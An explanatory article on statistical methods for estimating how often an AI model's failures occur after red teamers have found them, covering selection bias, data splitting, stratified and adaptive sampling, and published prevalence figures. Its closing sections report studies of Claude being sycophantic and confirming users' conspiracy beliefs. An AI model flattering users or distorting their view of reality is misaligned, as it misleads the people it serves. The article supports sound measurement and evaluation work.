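### How often ordinary intervals miss

A 90% confidence interval should contain the true value in 90% of repeated studies. Statisticians call this percentage coverage. The 90% holds only if the analyst fixed the question before seeing the data. Neufeld and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets for each of nine situations, chose the question from the data, and then calculated ordinary 90% intervals as if the question had been fixed in advance. In the table, signal is the size of the real differences the analyst is looking for.

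| What the data chose | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate with the highest estimate | 0.85% | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| A region with similar outcomes | 35.8% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Two clusters to compare | 37.0% | 85.8% | 90.6% |

When the signal is strong, the intervals work about as they should. The first row shows the worst case, where all the candidates are equally good and one has the highest estimate only by chance. With 100 such candidates, the top candidate's ordinary interval contains the true value only if none of the 100 estimates is more than 1.645 standard errors too high, which has a probability of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%.

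When one prompt has a much higher failure rate than the rest, the search selects it almost every time, so luck has little effect on the choice. If a team finds a prompt that fails on 90% of runs among others that fail on 1%, the measured rate needs almost no correction. Correction matters more when many prompts fail at similar rates, because luck can then determine which one is selected.

### Why wider intervals are not enough

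Write $S$ for the candidate that the data select and $\theta_S$ for its true value. An interval has unconditional coverage of $1-\alpha$ if

$$\Pr(\theta_S \in \mathrm{CI}_S) \ge 1-\alpha$$

averaged over everything that might have been selected. It has conditional coverage if the same holds for each possible choice $k$ separately:

$$\Pr(\theta_S \in \mathrm{CI}_S \mid S = k) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } k$$

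Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage, but the reverse is false. The Bonferroni correction, for example, guarantees only unconditional coverage. It divides the allowed error $\alpha$ by the number of candidates and widens every interval accordingly, so all the intervals are likely to contain their true values at once, including the interval for whichever candidate is selected.

Neufeld and colleagues tried this with one candidate whose true value was 4 and others whose true value was 0, all measured with a standard error of 1.

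| Coverage of 90% intervals | Ordinary | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 85.2% | 98.3% |
| Datasets where the best candidate won | 93.6% | 100% |
| Datasets where another candidate won | 0% | 81.1% |

The Bonferroni intervals look more than wide enough on average, but they often miss the true value when the wrong candidate is selected. A candidate with a true value of 0 can only score higher than one near 4 through a very large chance error, and even the widened interval often fails to include 0. The analyst then has the wrong candidate and a wrong estimate of its value.

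Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer conditional coverage, though they accept that others may reasonably settle for less. Their preference makes sense for model failures, because a team that sends engineers to fix the prompt with the highest failure rate needs a reliable estimate for that prompt. Intervals that would have been right if another prompt had ranked first don't help the team.

Widening an interval without moving its centre also makes it wider than it needs to be. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, point out that an interval centred on an inflated estimate must be wide enough to make up for the inflation. In their simulations of picking a winner, even the narrowest such interval that could reach the required coverage was wider on average than one that also corrected the centre. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's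 Curse*, get narrower intervals by correcting mainly for candidates close enough to the top to have had a real chance of winning. Their interval shrinks to the ordinary one as the winner's lead grows, but it guarantees only unconditional coverage.

### Conditioning on the selection

To get conditional coverage, an analyst can ask how likely the results were given that they passed the selection rule. Take the earlier example of 1,000 prompts with a true failure rate of 5%, where a team kept the 12 that failed at least three times in ten runs. Those 12 had 37 failures in 120 runs, or 31%. For a kept prompt, the number of failures $X$ follows a binomial distribution with everything below three cut off:

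$$P(X = x \mid X \ge 3) = \frac{\binom{10}{x}p^x(1-p)^{10-x}}{\sum_{j=3}^{10}\binom{10}{j}p^j(1-p)^{10-j}}, \qquad x = 3, \dots, 10$$

The 12 kept prompts must have at least 36 failures between them, whatever their true failure rate. The team saw 37, only one more than the minimum, which is weak evidence of a high rate. If the prompts share one elicitation probability, its maximum-likelihood estimate is 4.4%, close to the true 5%. The team has removed the chance inflation without running the model again.

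The corrected rate has a very wide exact 95% interval, from about 0.1% to 20%, because the selection rule guaranteed 36 of the 37 failures and left little else to estimate the rate from. Rerunning the 12 prompts ten times each and finding the expected six failures would give an interval of about 2% to 11%.

The same idea works for a winner. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, and the runner-up's estimate is $l$, then the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below $l$:

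$$Y_S \mid \{S = k,\ \text{runner-up} = l\} \sim \mathrm{TN}^{(l,\infty)}(\mu_k, \sigma^2)$$

The width of the interval depends on the winner's lead. If the lead is three standard errors, the lower end of a 95% interval is 2.04 standard errors below the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. If the lead is a tenth of a standard error, the lower end is about 37 standard errors below. For a failure rate, that interval would not exclude any value between zero and the estimate. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that the average length of such intervals is infinite.

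A corrected estimate can be less accurate than an uncorrected one. Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, simulated an analyst who estimates an effect only when it is statistically significant. When the true effect was small, correcting the estimate by conditioning on significance reduced its bias but made it vary so much that its typical error increased.

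They also discuss a simple rule for significance tests in this situation. When there is no real effect, p-values below 0.05 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. A team that follows up only results with $p \le 0.05$ and wants a 5% error rate among them should therefore require $p \le 0.05^2$, or 0.0025.

### The hybrid interval

The economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey proposed a way to stop these intervals from becoming so long. Their method splits the allowed error into two parts. Suppose the total is $\alpha = 5\%$ and the analyst reserves $\beta = 0.5\%$ for the first step.

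1. Calculate wide intervals that contain the true values of all the candidates at once with probability $1-\beta$, or 99.5%.
2. Calculate a conditional interval for the winner, assuming that the first step succeeded, with coverage of $(1-\alpha)/(1-\beta)$, or about 95.5%.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives 95%. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains that the first step rules out cases where an estimate is very far from its true value, which are the cases that make conditional intervals extremely wide. The final interval never extends beyond the winner's interval from the first step. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the resulting guarantee is unconditional. Zrnic and Fithian add that the method never quite returns to the ordinary interval, however far ahead the winner is, because the first step always uses up some of the allowed error. The method also assumes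 normally distributed estimates, which is unrealistic for a prompt with three failures in ten runs.

### Splitting the runs

A simpler approach is to select prompts using one part of the data and measure their failure rate using the rest. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 prompts fail 40% of the time and the other 980 fail 5% of the time. The team runs each prompt ten times and keeps the prompts that failed at least twice in the first five runs. It then calculates their failure rate from the other five.

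| | Choose on all ten runs | Choose on five, measure on five |
|---|---|---|
| Truly bad prompts kept | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Other prompts kept | 11 | 22 |
| Failure rate on the runs used to choose | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| True failure rate of the kept prompts | 25.9% | 18.1% |

With the split, the team should find about 32 failures in the 177 runs it set aside, a rate of 18.1%. The ordinary 95% interval, which needs no special formula, is roughly 13% to 24%. The split makes the team's choice of prompts somewhat less accurate, so the team misses more of the bad prompts and keeps twice as many of the others. The 18.1% is also still more than three times the 5.7% failure rate over all 1,000 prompts.

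The great advantage of splitting is that it allows any method of selection. Neufeld and colleagues note that the analyst can improvise the method and change it along the way, provided they never look at the data set aside.

To estimate the failure rate of a single prompt, the team has to split each prompt's runs between the two halves. If it split the prompts instead and picked the worst one in the first half, the second half would contain no runs of that prompt. Splitting the prompts works only for questions about a group of prompts, such as requests for legal citations, that appears in both halves.

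If the team recorded only totals, such as three failures in ten runs, it can still make a split afterwards. It draws five of the ten runs at random, counts how many of the three failures fall among them, and uses that count to choose. The remaining failures give an independent count for measuring. Statisticians call this data thinning, and it works for several other distributions. For a normal estimate $Y$ with known variance $\sigma^2$, the analyst adds random noise:

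$$Y^{\text{sel}} = \varepsilon Y + \zeta, \qquad Y^{\text{inf}} = Y - Y^{\text{sel}}, \qquad \zeta \sim N(0,\ \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2)$$

The two parts are independent, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of the information used to choose prompts. But a single yes-or-no result can't be thinned, so a team that ran each prompt once and kept the ones that failed has no second part for measuring the failure rate.

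An even split makes the final interval about 41% wider than an ordinary one, however clear the choice was. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, avoid much of this cost by randomising the choice itself. Instead of always taking the candidate with the highest estimate, they pick candidate $j$ with probability

$$\Pr(\text{select } j \mid T) = \frac{e^{T_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{T_i/\tau}}$$

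where $T$ holds the estimates and $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. A clear leader almost always wins, while near-ties can go either way. Because the analyst wrote this rule, its effect on the distribution of the winner's estimate is known exactly, and the analyst can use all the data to correct for it.

In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, the usual conditional intervals were 70% longer than this method's when the candidates were hard to tell apart, and 19% longer when they were easy. Splitting the data gave intervals about as long as this method's but noticeably worse choices of winner. The method needs enough data for the estimates to be roughly normal, and two analysts using it on the same data may pick different winners.

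### Grouping similar failures

Testers often read a batch of outputs, sort similar ones into groups and ask how the groups differ. Biologists do the same with cells. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, use a program to cluster the cells, and test which genes differ in activity between clusters. Because the program grouped the cells by gene activity, some genes will differ in activity between clusters even if all the cells are of one type.

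Splitting the cells into two halves doesn't solve this. The cells in the second half still have to be assigned to the clusters found in the first, and that means looking at their gene activity, which is what the biologist wants to test.

Neufeld and colleagues compared several remedies on blood cells whose types were already known. In 1,000 cells of a single type, the ordinary test produced the most misleadingly small p-values. Thinning each gene count helped, but the p-values were still too small, probably because the counts did not follow the assumed distribution. Conditioning on the clusters worked fairly well, though small changes in data preparation made it much worse. In a mixture of two types, where the differences were real, the ordinary test identified 800 of 1,000 genes and the corrected methods identified between 644 and 714.

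For model failures, the same problem arises if a team groups outputs partly by their confident tone and then reports that one group is unusually confident. The team can avoid this by turning a group into a written case definition and counting how many new outputs meet it. Someone still has to read each new output to grade it, but the share that meets the definition is what the team wants to know.

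### Testing where failures concentrate

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) applies these ideas to language models. Its procedure, JANUS, tests whether a model fails more often on questions with some property, such as long text or indirect wording. The size of this pattern, called its lift, is the error rate on questions with the property minus the error rate on the rest.

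The auditor first lists the properties to test, without looking at the errors, and divides the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, JANUS makes decoys by shuffling which questions have a property, so that any lift a decoy shows must be due to chance. With $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, it estimates the share of false findings at a threshold $\tau$ as

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

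where $D(\tau)$ and $R(\tau)$ are the numbers of decoys and real properties with a lift of at least $\tau$ in either direction. It takes the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate to 10% or less. For example, with ten properties and 200 decoys, six properties can pass together only if at most 12 decoys do. JANUS then confirms a property if its lift on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

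Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on 160 questions that they had designed themselves. Each question asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Some needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others needed three. The model answered 102 correctly, and JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties:

| Property | Lift in discovery | Lift on holdout |
|---|---|---|
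| Three lookups | +67 points | +48 points |
| Three lookups, indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Three lookups, indirect question, confusing extra rows | +44 | +34 |
| Three lookups, confusing extra rows | +27 | +42 |
| Three lookups, tables flattened into text | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | −25 | −30 |

The first five all reflect the difficulty of following three lookups, so they are closer to one finding than five. The three largest lifts shrank on the holdout set and the three smallest grew, which is consistent with regression to the mean, although each set had only 80 questions.

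JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue (150 questions, seven properties) and LongBench v2 (115 questions, 41 properties). SliceLine, a tool that searches for groups with high error rates, did find some in these samples, including groups in LongBench v2 with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, one property's lift shrank from −36 points in the discovery data to −5 in the holdout data.

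The lack of confirmed patterns is weak evidence that none exist. In simulations with samples of this size, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The confirmation rate reached about 80% only when the true difference was 36 to 37 points, or 46 to 47 points in the LongBench v2 setup. If a model failed on 40% of one kind of question and 20% of another, JANUS would probably miss the difference.

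The decoys don't seem to improve on older methods either. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, picked the same six properties when combined with the same holdout check. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so no real patterns remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of LongBench v2 trials, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. In a similar run, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the JANUS figure from 8.4% to 3.7%. The holdout set is more useful, and any team can use one without the decoys.

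### Correcting a leaderboard

Leaderboards are an easier case, because the selection rule is simple and the losing models' scores are available. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck adds 0.9 points to the top score on SWE-bench Verified. To correct for it, they repeatedly simulate smaller leaderboards by drawing $m$ of the benchmark's $N$ tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranking the models again. Each time, they record how far the new winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They multiply the average excess by $\sqrt{m/N}$ to allow for the smaller number of tasks, and subtract the result from the top score.

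Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and was largest for a set of only 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues used half of each benchmark's tasks to pick a winner and the other half to score it again. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. The correction matters for claims of progress because the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points due to luck.

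A team could correct the failure rate of its worst prompt in much the same way if it had run every prompt under the same conditions and kept all the results, but not if it had kept only the prompts that failed. Xu and colleagues also limit their claim to the kind of tasks in the benchmark, and say that its relevance to real use depends on how representative those tasks are.

### What no correction can recover

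Conditioning requires a selection rule that someone can write down, such as "keep prompts with three or more failures in ten runs." A red teamer's search usually doesn't follow one. The tester may try an idea, notice something odd in a reply, reword the prompt and drop two other lines of attack. To condition on that search, a statistician would need to know what the tester would have done after every reply the model might have given. Neufeld and colleagues say this kind of unrecorded exploration is unlikely to suit full conditioning. Automated searches are more promising because a team can save the program and its settings, but working out the effect of a complicated search may still be impractical. For most human searches, setting some runs aside is the only realistic option.

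Even a perfect correction would remove only the inflation due to chance. The team that counted 60 failures in 200 prompts did not pick those prompts by their results, so selective inference would leave its 30% rate unchanged, which is 1,500 times the prevalence.

The 160 questions about renewal codes show the same limit on a smaller scale. Repantis and colleagues designed the set so that half the questions needed three lookups. The model failed on 65% of those and 7.5% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 36%. If only one question in 20 from real users needed three lookups, the same model's error rate would be about 10%. The holdout set can't reveal this difference, because it has the same mix of questions as the discovery set.

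No calculation on the search results alone can fix population mismatch. Suppose that prompts like the team's 200 make up one in 1,500 turns of real use for one chatbot and one in 15 for another, and that both chatbots fail on 30% of such prompts and never on anything else. The prevalence is 0.02% for the first and 2% for the second. A team testing either chatbot with those 200 prompts would expect 60 failures.

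## Which sampling plans give an honest rate for a failure already found?

A random sample of 5,000 real turns would be enough to tell those two chatbots apart, because the first should fail about once and the second about 100 times.

### A fresh random sample

In the simplest design, the team fixes the case definition and the grader, sets aside everything it collected during the search, draws turns at random from the target population, and counts the failures. The team can try out the definition and the grader on the search data before fixing them. If the search covered last month's logs, the easiest way to get a fresh sample is to draw it from this month's, as long as the model hasn't changed. For a model that isn't out yet, the team can replay past conversations, as Williams and colleagues did.

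With $k$ failures in $n$ turns, the estimate is $\hat{p} = k/n$. The textbook interval of 1.96 standard errors either side works badly for small counts, and has no width at all when $k$ is zero. The Wilson score interval works better. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the failure with a prevalence of 20 per 100,000 turns, a typical sample would give these results:

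| Turns graded | Failures expected | 95% interval, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 3 | 7 to 59 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 11 to 37 |
| 500,000 | 100 | 16 to 24 |

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules. It states that an error of at most 20% requires roughly 100 positive cases, as listed in the last row of the table.

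A language model can label half a million turns, which is too many for human readers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses a language model to label over a million items a day, at about 5% of the cost of human review. A large developer can therefore often afford the plain design, and probably should use it when it can, because there is less to get wrong. Teams that rely on human graders usually need a more efficient design.

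A sample with no failures also gives information. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent turns is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a sample of n turns with no failures puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. For 200 turns, that limit is 1.5%, which is 75 times the prevalence in the running example. Lowering the limit to that prevalence, 0.02%, takes 15,000 failure-free turns. Sheahan and Carroll used the same arithmetic to plan their test on old public chats. With 100,000 replies per model, they had a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of any failure with a rate of 0.003%.

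The rule applies only to the population the sample came from. For example, GPT-5.4's 0.0% for non-violent wrongdoing on Challenging Prompts gives no upper bound on its failure rate in real use.

Both the interval and the rule of three assume independent turns. Turns from one conversation often fail together, so 500 turns from 20 conversations hold much less information than 500 turns from 500 conversations. Drawing at most one turn per conversation avoids this, but it changes each turn's chance of being sampled, which the team then has to correct for.

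### Sampling suspicious turns more heavily

A team usually learns something about where failures occur while searching for them. It might find, for example, that invented court rulings mostly appear in replies that name a case but link to no source. The team can use this to build a detector, a program that flags suspicious turns using little compute, and run it over the whole target population.

Suppose a detector for some other failure flags 1% of turns. The team grades 1,000 flagged turns, drawn at random, and finds 150 failures. It also grades 4,000 random unflagged turns and finds one. This is stratified sampling, and the estimate weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of all turns:

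$$0.01 \times \frac{150}{1{,}000} + 0.99 \times \frac{1}{4{,}000} = 0.00175$$

The estimate is 175 failures per 100,000 turns. Reporting only the 15% failure rate among flagged turns would overstate the overall rate by a factor of 86. The detector doesn't need to be accurate, because a bad one makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.01^2 \times \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{1{,}000} + 0.99^2 \times \frac{0.00025 \times 0.99975}{4{,}000}} \approx 0.00027$$

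or 27 per 100,000. A plain random sample of 5,000 turns would have a standard error of 59 per 100,000, and matching the stratified design would take about 23,600 turns.

However, 83% of the variance comes from the unflagged group, where the team found only one failure. If it had found two, the estimate would have been 200 per 100,000. If it had found none, which happens 37% of the time at a true rate of 1 in 4,000, the estimate would have been 150 and the calculated standard error would have dropped to 11. The estimate would have looked more precise, although by the rule of three the unflagged turns could still have been adding as many as 74 failures per 100,000.

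Liu warns that with few positives in the low-risk groups, the usual formula tends to understate the error, and that drawing fewer items from those groups makes the problem worse. In this example, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 121 to 228 per 100,000. Calculating a Wilson interval for each group, then combining the distances from the estimates to the limits separately on each side, gives roughly 146 to 292, which properly accounts for failures the detector may be missing. YouTube uses a related method, the stratified Wilson interval, which performed well in simulations resembling its data.

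Shifting more of the sample to flagged turns would make the estimate less precise, even though the failures are concentrated there. With 4,000 flagged turns and 1,000 unflagged ones, the standard error would be about 50, hardly better than ignoring the detector. Liu derives a better rule, which is to sample each group at a rate proportional to the square root of its failure rate. Flagged turns fail 600 times as often as unflagged ones here, so the rule would sample them at about 24.5 times the rate. The original split sampled them at about 25 times the rate, so it was almost ideal.

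How much grading a detector saves depends mostly on how many failures it misses. Suppose a detector for the failure with a prevalence of 20 per 100,000 flags 0.1% of turns and catches 15 of the 20. Grading about 138,000 turns, 131,000 of them unflagged, would then give the same precision as grading 500,000 random turns. If the detector caught 19 of the 20, about 32,000 turns would be enough. A weak detector saves little. Stratifying on the user's worsening mood, the signal that Sheahan used, would save at most 3% of the grading, because the rate of violations only doubles when the user's mood worsens.

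### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

Stratified sampling is a special case of a more general method. Number the turns in the target population from 1 to $N$. Let $q_i$ be the chance that turn $i$ enters the sample $s$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the turn is a failure and 0 if not. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in s} \frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

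A failure that had a 1 in 100 chance of being sampled counts as 100 failures if it is sampled. It therefore counts once on average over all the samples the team might have drawn, so the estimate is unbiased whatever the chances were. If the population in the last example is 10 million turns, each flagged turn had a 1 in 100 chance of being sampled and each unflagged turn had a 1 in 2,475 chance. The estimated number of failures is $150 \times 100 + 1 \times 2{,}475 = 17{,}475$, or 175 per 100,000 again.

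The method doesn't work if some turns have no chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for cases that are never sampled. A team that graded only flagged turns would have estimated 150 per 100,000 instead of 175, and a larger sample would not have corrected the error.

Teams can create such gaps by accident if they set sampling rates from past results, a method Liu describes. If past samples had no violations among low-scoring videos, the estimated violation rate there is zero, so the plan stops drawing them and the team can never discover that the estimate was wrong. One protection is to mix the weighted plan with a plain random one. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the draws is plain random, no case can have more than $1/\lambda$ times its weight in a plain random sample. Liu suggests a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5.

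Weights also correct the bias that comes from grading one turn per conversation. Suppose 90% of conversations have 2 turns and 10% have 32, and the model fails on 1% of turns in the long conversations and never in the short ones. The long conversations contain 64% of all turns, so the prevalence is 0.64%. But if a team picks conversations at random and grades one random turn from each, only 10% of the graded turns come from long conversations, and the team finds a rate of 0.1%. Weighting each graded turn by the length of its conversation, then dividing by the total of the weights, gives an estimate of about 0.64%.

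### Finding one failure and looking nearby

Testers who find a failure often try similar prompts next, much as social scientists who study hidden groups use the members they find to reach others. Thompson, in *Adaptive Sampling in Behavioral Surveys*, cites a study of 100 crack cocaine users in Philadelphia and Newark. The investigators went to known drug-dealing areas, talked to people they took for users or dealers, and asked to be referred to others. This kind of snowball sampling finds enough people to study but usually can't show how common they are. Random sampling can estimate how common a group is but may find too few members to study. A national survey of sexual behaviour, prompted largely by the AIDS epidemic, reached 3,432 people, and only six reported having tested positive for HIV.

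Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, proposed a design that samples further around the cases it finds and still gives an unbiased estimate. The researcher first draws units at random. Whenever a unit meets a stated condition, such as containing a rare bird, the researcher adds its neighbours, then the neighbours of any that also meet the condition, and so on until no new unit qualifies. A set of linked units that all meet the condition is called a network, and drawing any one of them brings in the rest.

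Suppose a team sorts all prompts into 1,000 groups that receive equal use. The model always fails on 10 of the groups, which are neighbours of one another and of no other group, and never fails on the rest, so the prevalence is 1%. The team draws 50 groups at random and adds the rest of the network if it hits any part of it. The chance of a hit is

$$1 - \binom{990}{50}\Big/\binom{1000}{50} \approx 0.403$$

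After a hit, the team has 10 failing groups in a sample of slightly under 60. The weighted estimate divides the network's 10 failures by 0.403, the chance of finding the network, and then by 1,000. This gives $\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{10}{0.403}$, or 2.5%.

| | Network hit (40% of samples) | Network missed (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw failure rate | about 17% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Weighted estimate | 2.5% | 0% | 1.0% |

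The weighted estimate is right on average, but no single sample gives the right answer. Meeden and Qureshi (2024) criticise the method for this in *Adaptive cluster sampling, a quasi Bayesian approach*. When the initial sample is small and the species is rare, the method often gives an estimate of zero, which is balanced by estimates that are too high when it finds many cases. They propose building in a prior belief that the species is rare, and their estimates were more accurate in simulations. But they left out samples with almost no cases, which would be most samples in the example above. They think a sensible estimate from such samples needs further information.

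Following up the neighbours also adds little precision in this example. The typical error would be 1.4 percentage points with the first 50 groups alone and 1.2 with the weighted estimate. Thompson shows that the design improves precision more when units within a network differ a lot. If two of the ten groups failed on 90% of runs and the other eight on 5%, the prevalence would be 0.22%. The typical error would then be 0.56 points with only the first 50 groups, because the result would depend on which kind of group the team drew. Measuring the whole network would cut it to 0.27 points. That is still larger than the prevalence, so the team would need to start with far more than 50 groups.

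The estimate is unbiased only under two conditions, which ordinary red teaming doesn't meet. The initial sample must be random, so a team can't start from the index case. The researcher must also define in advance which prompt groups are neighbours, without regard to which ones fail. If group A is a neighbour of group B, B must also be a neighbour of A. A team could link all prompt groups that share a topic or a tool, and save the list before running anything. A tester who decides what counts as similar after reading a failure can't calculate the chance of finding each network.

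The researcher often can't work out the chance of selecting a neighbour that turns out not to fail, because it may border other networks that the sample missed. The simple estimates therefore ignore such neighbours unless they were in the initial random draw. One large network could also use up the whole budget. Thompson suggests dividing the population into strata beforehand and, if time runs short, making the condition stricter in the remaining strata, which doesn't bias the estimate.

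For most teams that have logs, a detector is probably better than adaptive sampling, because it uses the same knowledge about where failures cluster and makes the sample size predictable. Adaptive sampling is better when nobody knows in advance where the clusters are, or when the team mainly wants many related failures to study and would also like a rate.

### How online platforms count rare violations

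Social media companies faced this problem before AI developers did. They remove posts that break their rules, but the number of removals doesn't show how much rule-breaking content users still see. Facebook (2021) says the share of removed hate speech that its own systems found before anyone reported it rose from 23.6% to over 97%. That figure describes only the posts Facebook caught, so the company treats prevalence, which covers what it missed, as its most important measure.

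The unit counted is usually a view of a post. One post can reach a huge audience while another goes unseen, so the number of bad posts is a poor measure of harm (Facebook, 2019).

Pinterest draws a new sample every day. Dobi and colleagues give item $j$ a sampling weight of

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j + \epsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views that day, $s_j$ is a risk score from the company's safety models, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. New items with no score yet get a typical one, such as the day's median. The risk score affects only which items the system draws. A separate language model decides whether each item breaks the policy, and the estimate divides by the chance of selection. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 compared with weighting by views alone.

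Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures secret, so Dobi and colleagues published tests of the method on simulated data with a violation rate of 0.5%. Weighting the sampling by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly a further 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score. With such extreme weights, the sample rarely includes a violation with a low score, and when it does, that one item dominates the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much less accurate, the intervals became up to 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

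Two of their findings from real use are relevant to AI developers. Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so the number of complaints about a failure may be a poor measure of how common it is. In many policy areas, inconsistent labelling and shifts in the topics people posted about caused more of the day-to-day changes than sampling error did, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the inconsistency or the shifts.

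Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) contains an example of the labelling problem. The reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. It also plans to use AI tools in the measurement for its next reports, which could cause another jump. An organisation that has to change its grader can have the old and new graders label the same sample to see how much of the difference comes from the grader.

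### Prevalence figures from AI developers

Besides the OpenAI figures for disallowed content and signs of mental distress, AI developers have published a few rates for behaviours that people had already noticed. After reports linked long conversations with AI to delusions, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how a chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, for example when Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them.

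That is about 1,140 conversations, so the sampling error is about 0.004 percentage points either way. The screening adds more uncertainty, because a cheaper model discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant before the main grader saw them. In a validation test, this screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe problem. If it also lost 10% of the severe reality distortions, the true rate would be about 0.084%, which is outside the sampling error. It may have lost fewer, since severe cases are presumably easier to recognise. Grading a random sample of the discarded conversations would show how many it lost, but the sample would need tens of thousands of conversations, because fewer than one in 10,000 would be a missed case. The screen also removed conversations with malicious users, but this was deliberate, since the estimate was not meant to cover them.

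Sharma and colleagues also looked at how the problem changed over a year, using conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Moderate and severe cases became more common in this data. They do not conclude that Claude got worse, because the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. The December sample is a much better basis for a rate than the feedback data.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or praising users too readily. The company drew a million conversations at random from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 38,000 of these asked for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationship advice and 38% for spirituality. Someone who quoted the 25% as Claude's rate of sycophancy would be off by a wide margin,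 because sycophantic guidance made up only about 0.5% of the 639,000 conversations. (Claude may also have been sycophantic in conversations that didn't ask for guidance, which the study didn't grade.)

Anthropic tested new models separately from this estimate, by having them continue conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately adverse and uses the results only to compare models.

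The third case is less serious. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained about the model's tone, and a safety researcher at the company had noticed it talking about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company then counted the words in ChatGPT's replies and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. After GPT-5.4, the company looked again and found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

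A team that tested only the Nerdy personality would have overstated the overall rate by a factor of 27, and a team that left it out would have missed two-thirds of the goblin mentions. The personality setting would be a good basis for stratified sampling, because OpenAI knows it for every reply without needing a detector. Nerdy replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the others, so by the square-root rule a sample should include them at about nine times the rate. Counting a word is quick and consistent, but it works only when the word is a good case definition. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog", for example, were legitimate.

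### A protocol

A team that has found a failure and has access to logs can estimate its prevalence as follows.

1. Write the case definition, choose the unit of count, and state the target population with its dates and exclusions. Use the search data to find ambiguous cases and settle them.
2. Freeze the definition, the grader and the model version. If any of them has to change later, draw a new sample or grade the whole sample again.
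3. Keep the index case and everything else from the search out of the count.
4. Choose the sample size from the lowest rate that would matter. For a rate $r$, about $3/r$ turns give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about $100/r$ give an error of roughly 20%.
5. If that is too many turns to grade, build a detector from the search data and run it on the whole population. Sample flagged and unflagged turns in proportion to the square roots of their likely failure rates, and give every turn some chance of selection.
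6. Draw the sample with a random number generator, and save each turn's chance of selection.
7. Mix the flagged and unflagged turns before grading, so that the grader can't tell which are which.
8. Have people check a random part of the sample, including turns that the grader passed, to measure the grader's mistakes and correct the rate for them.
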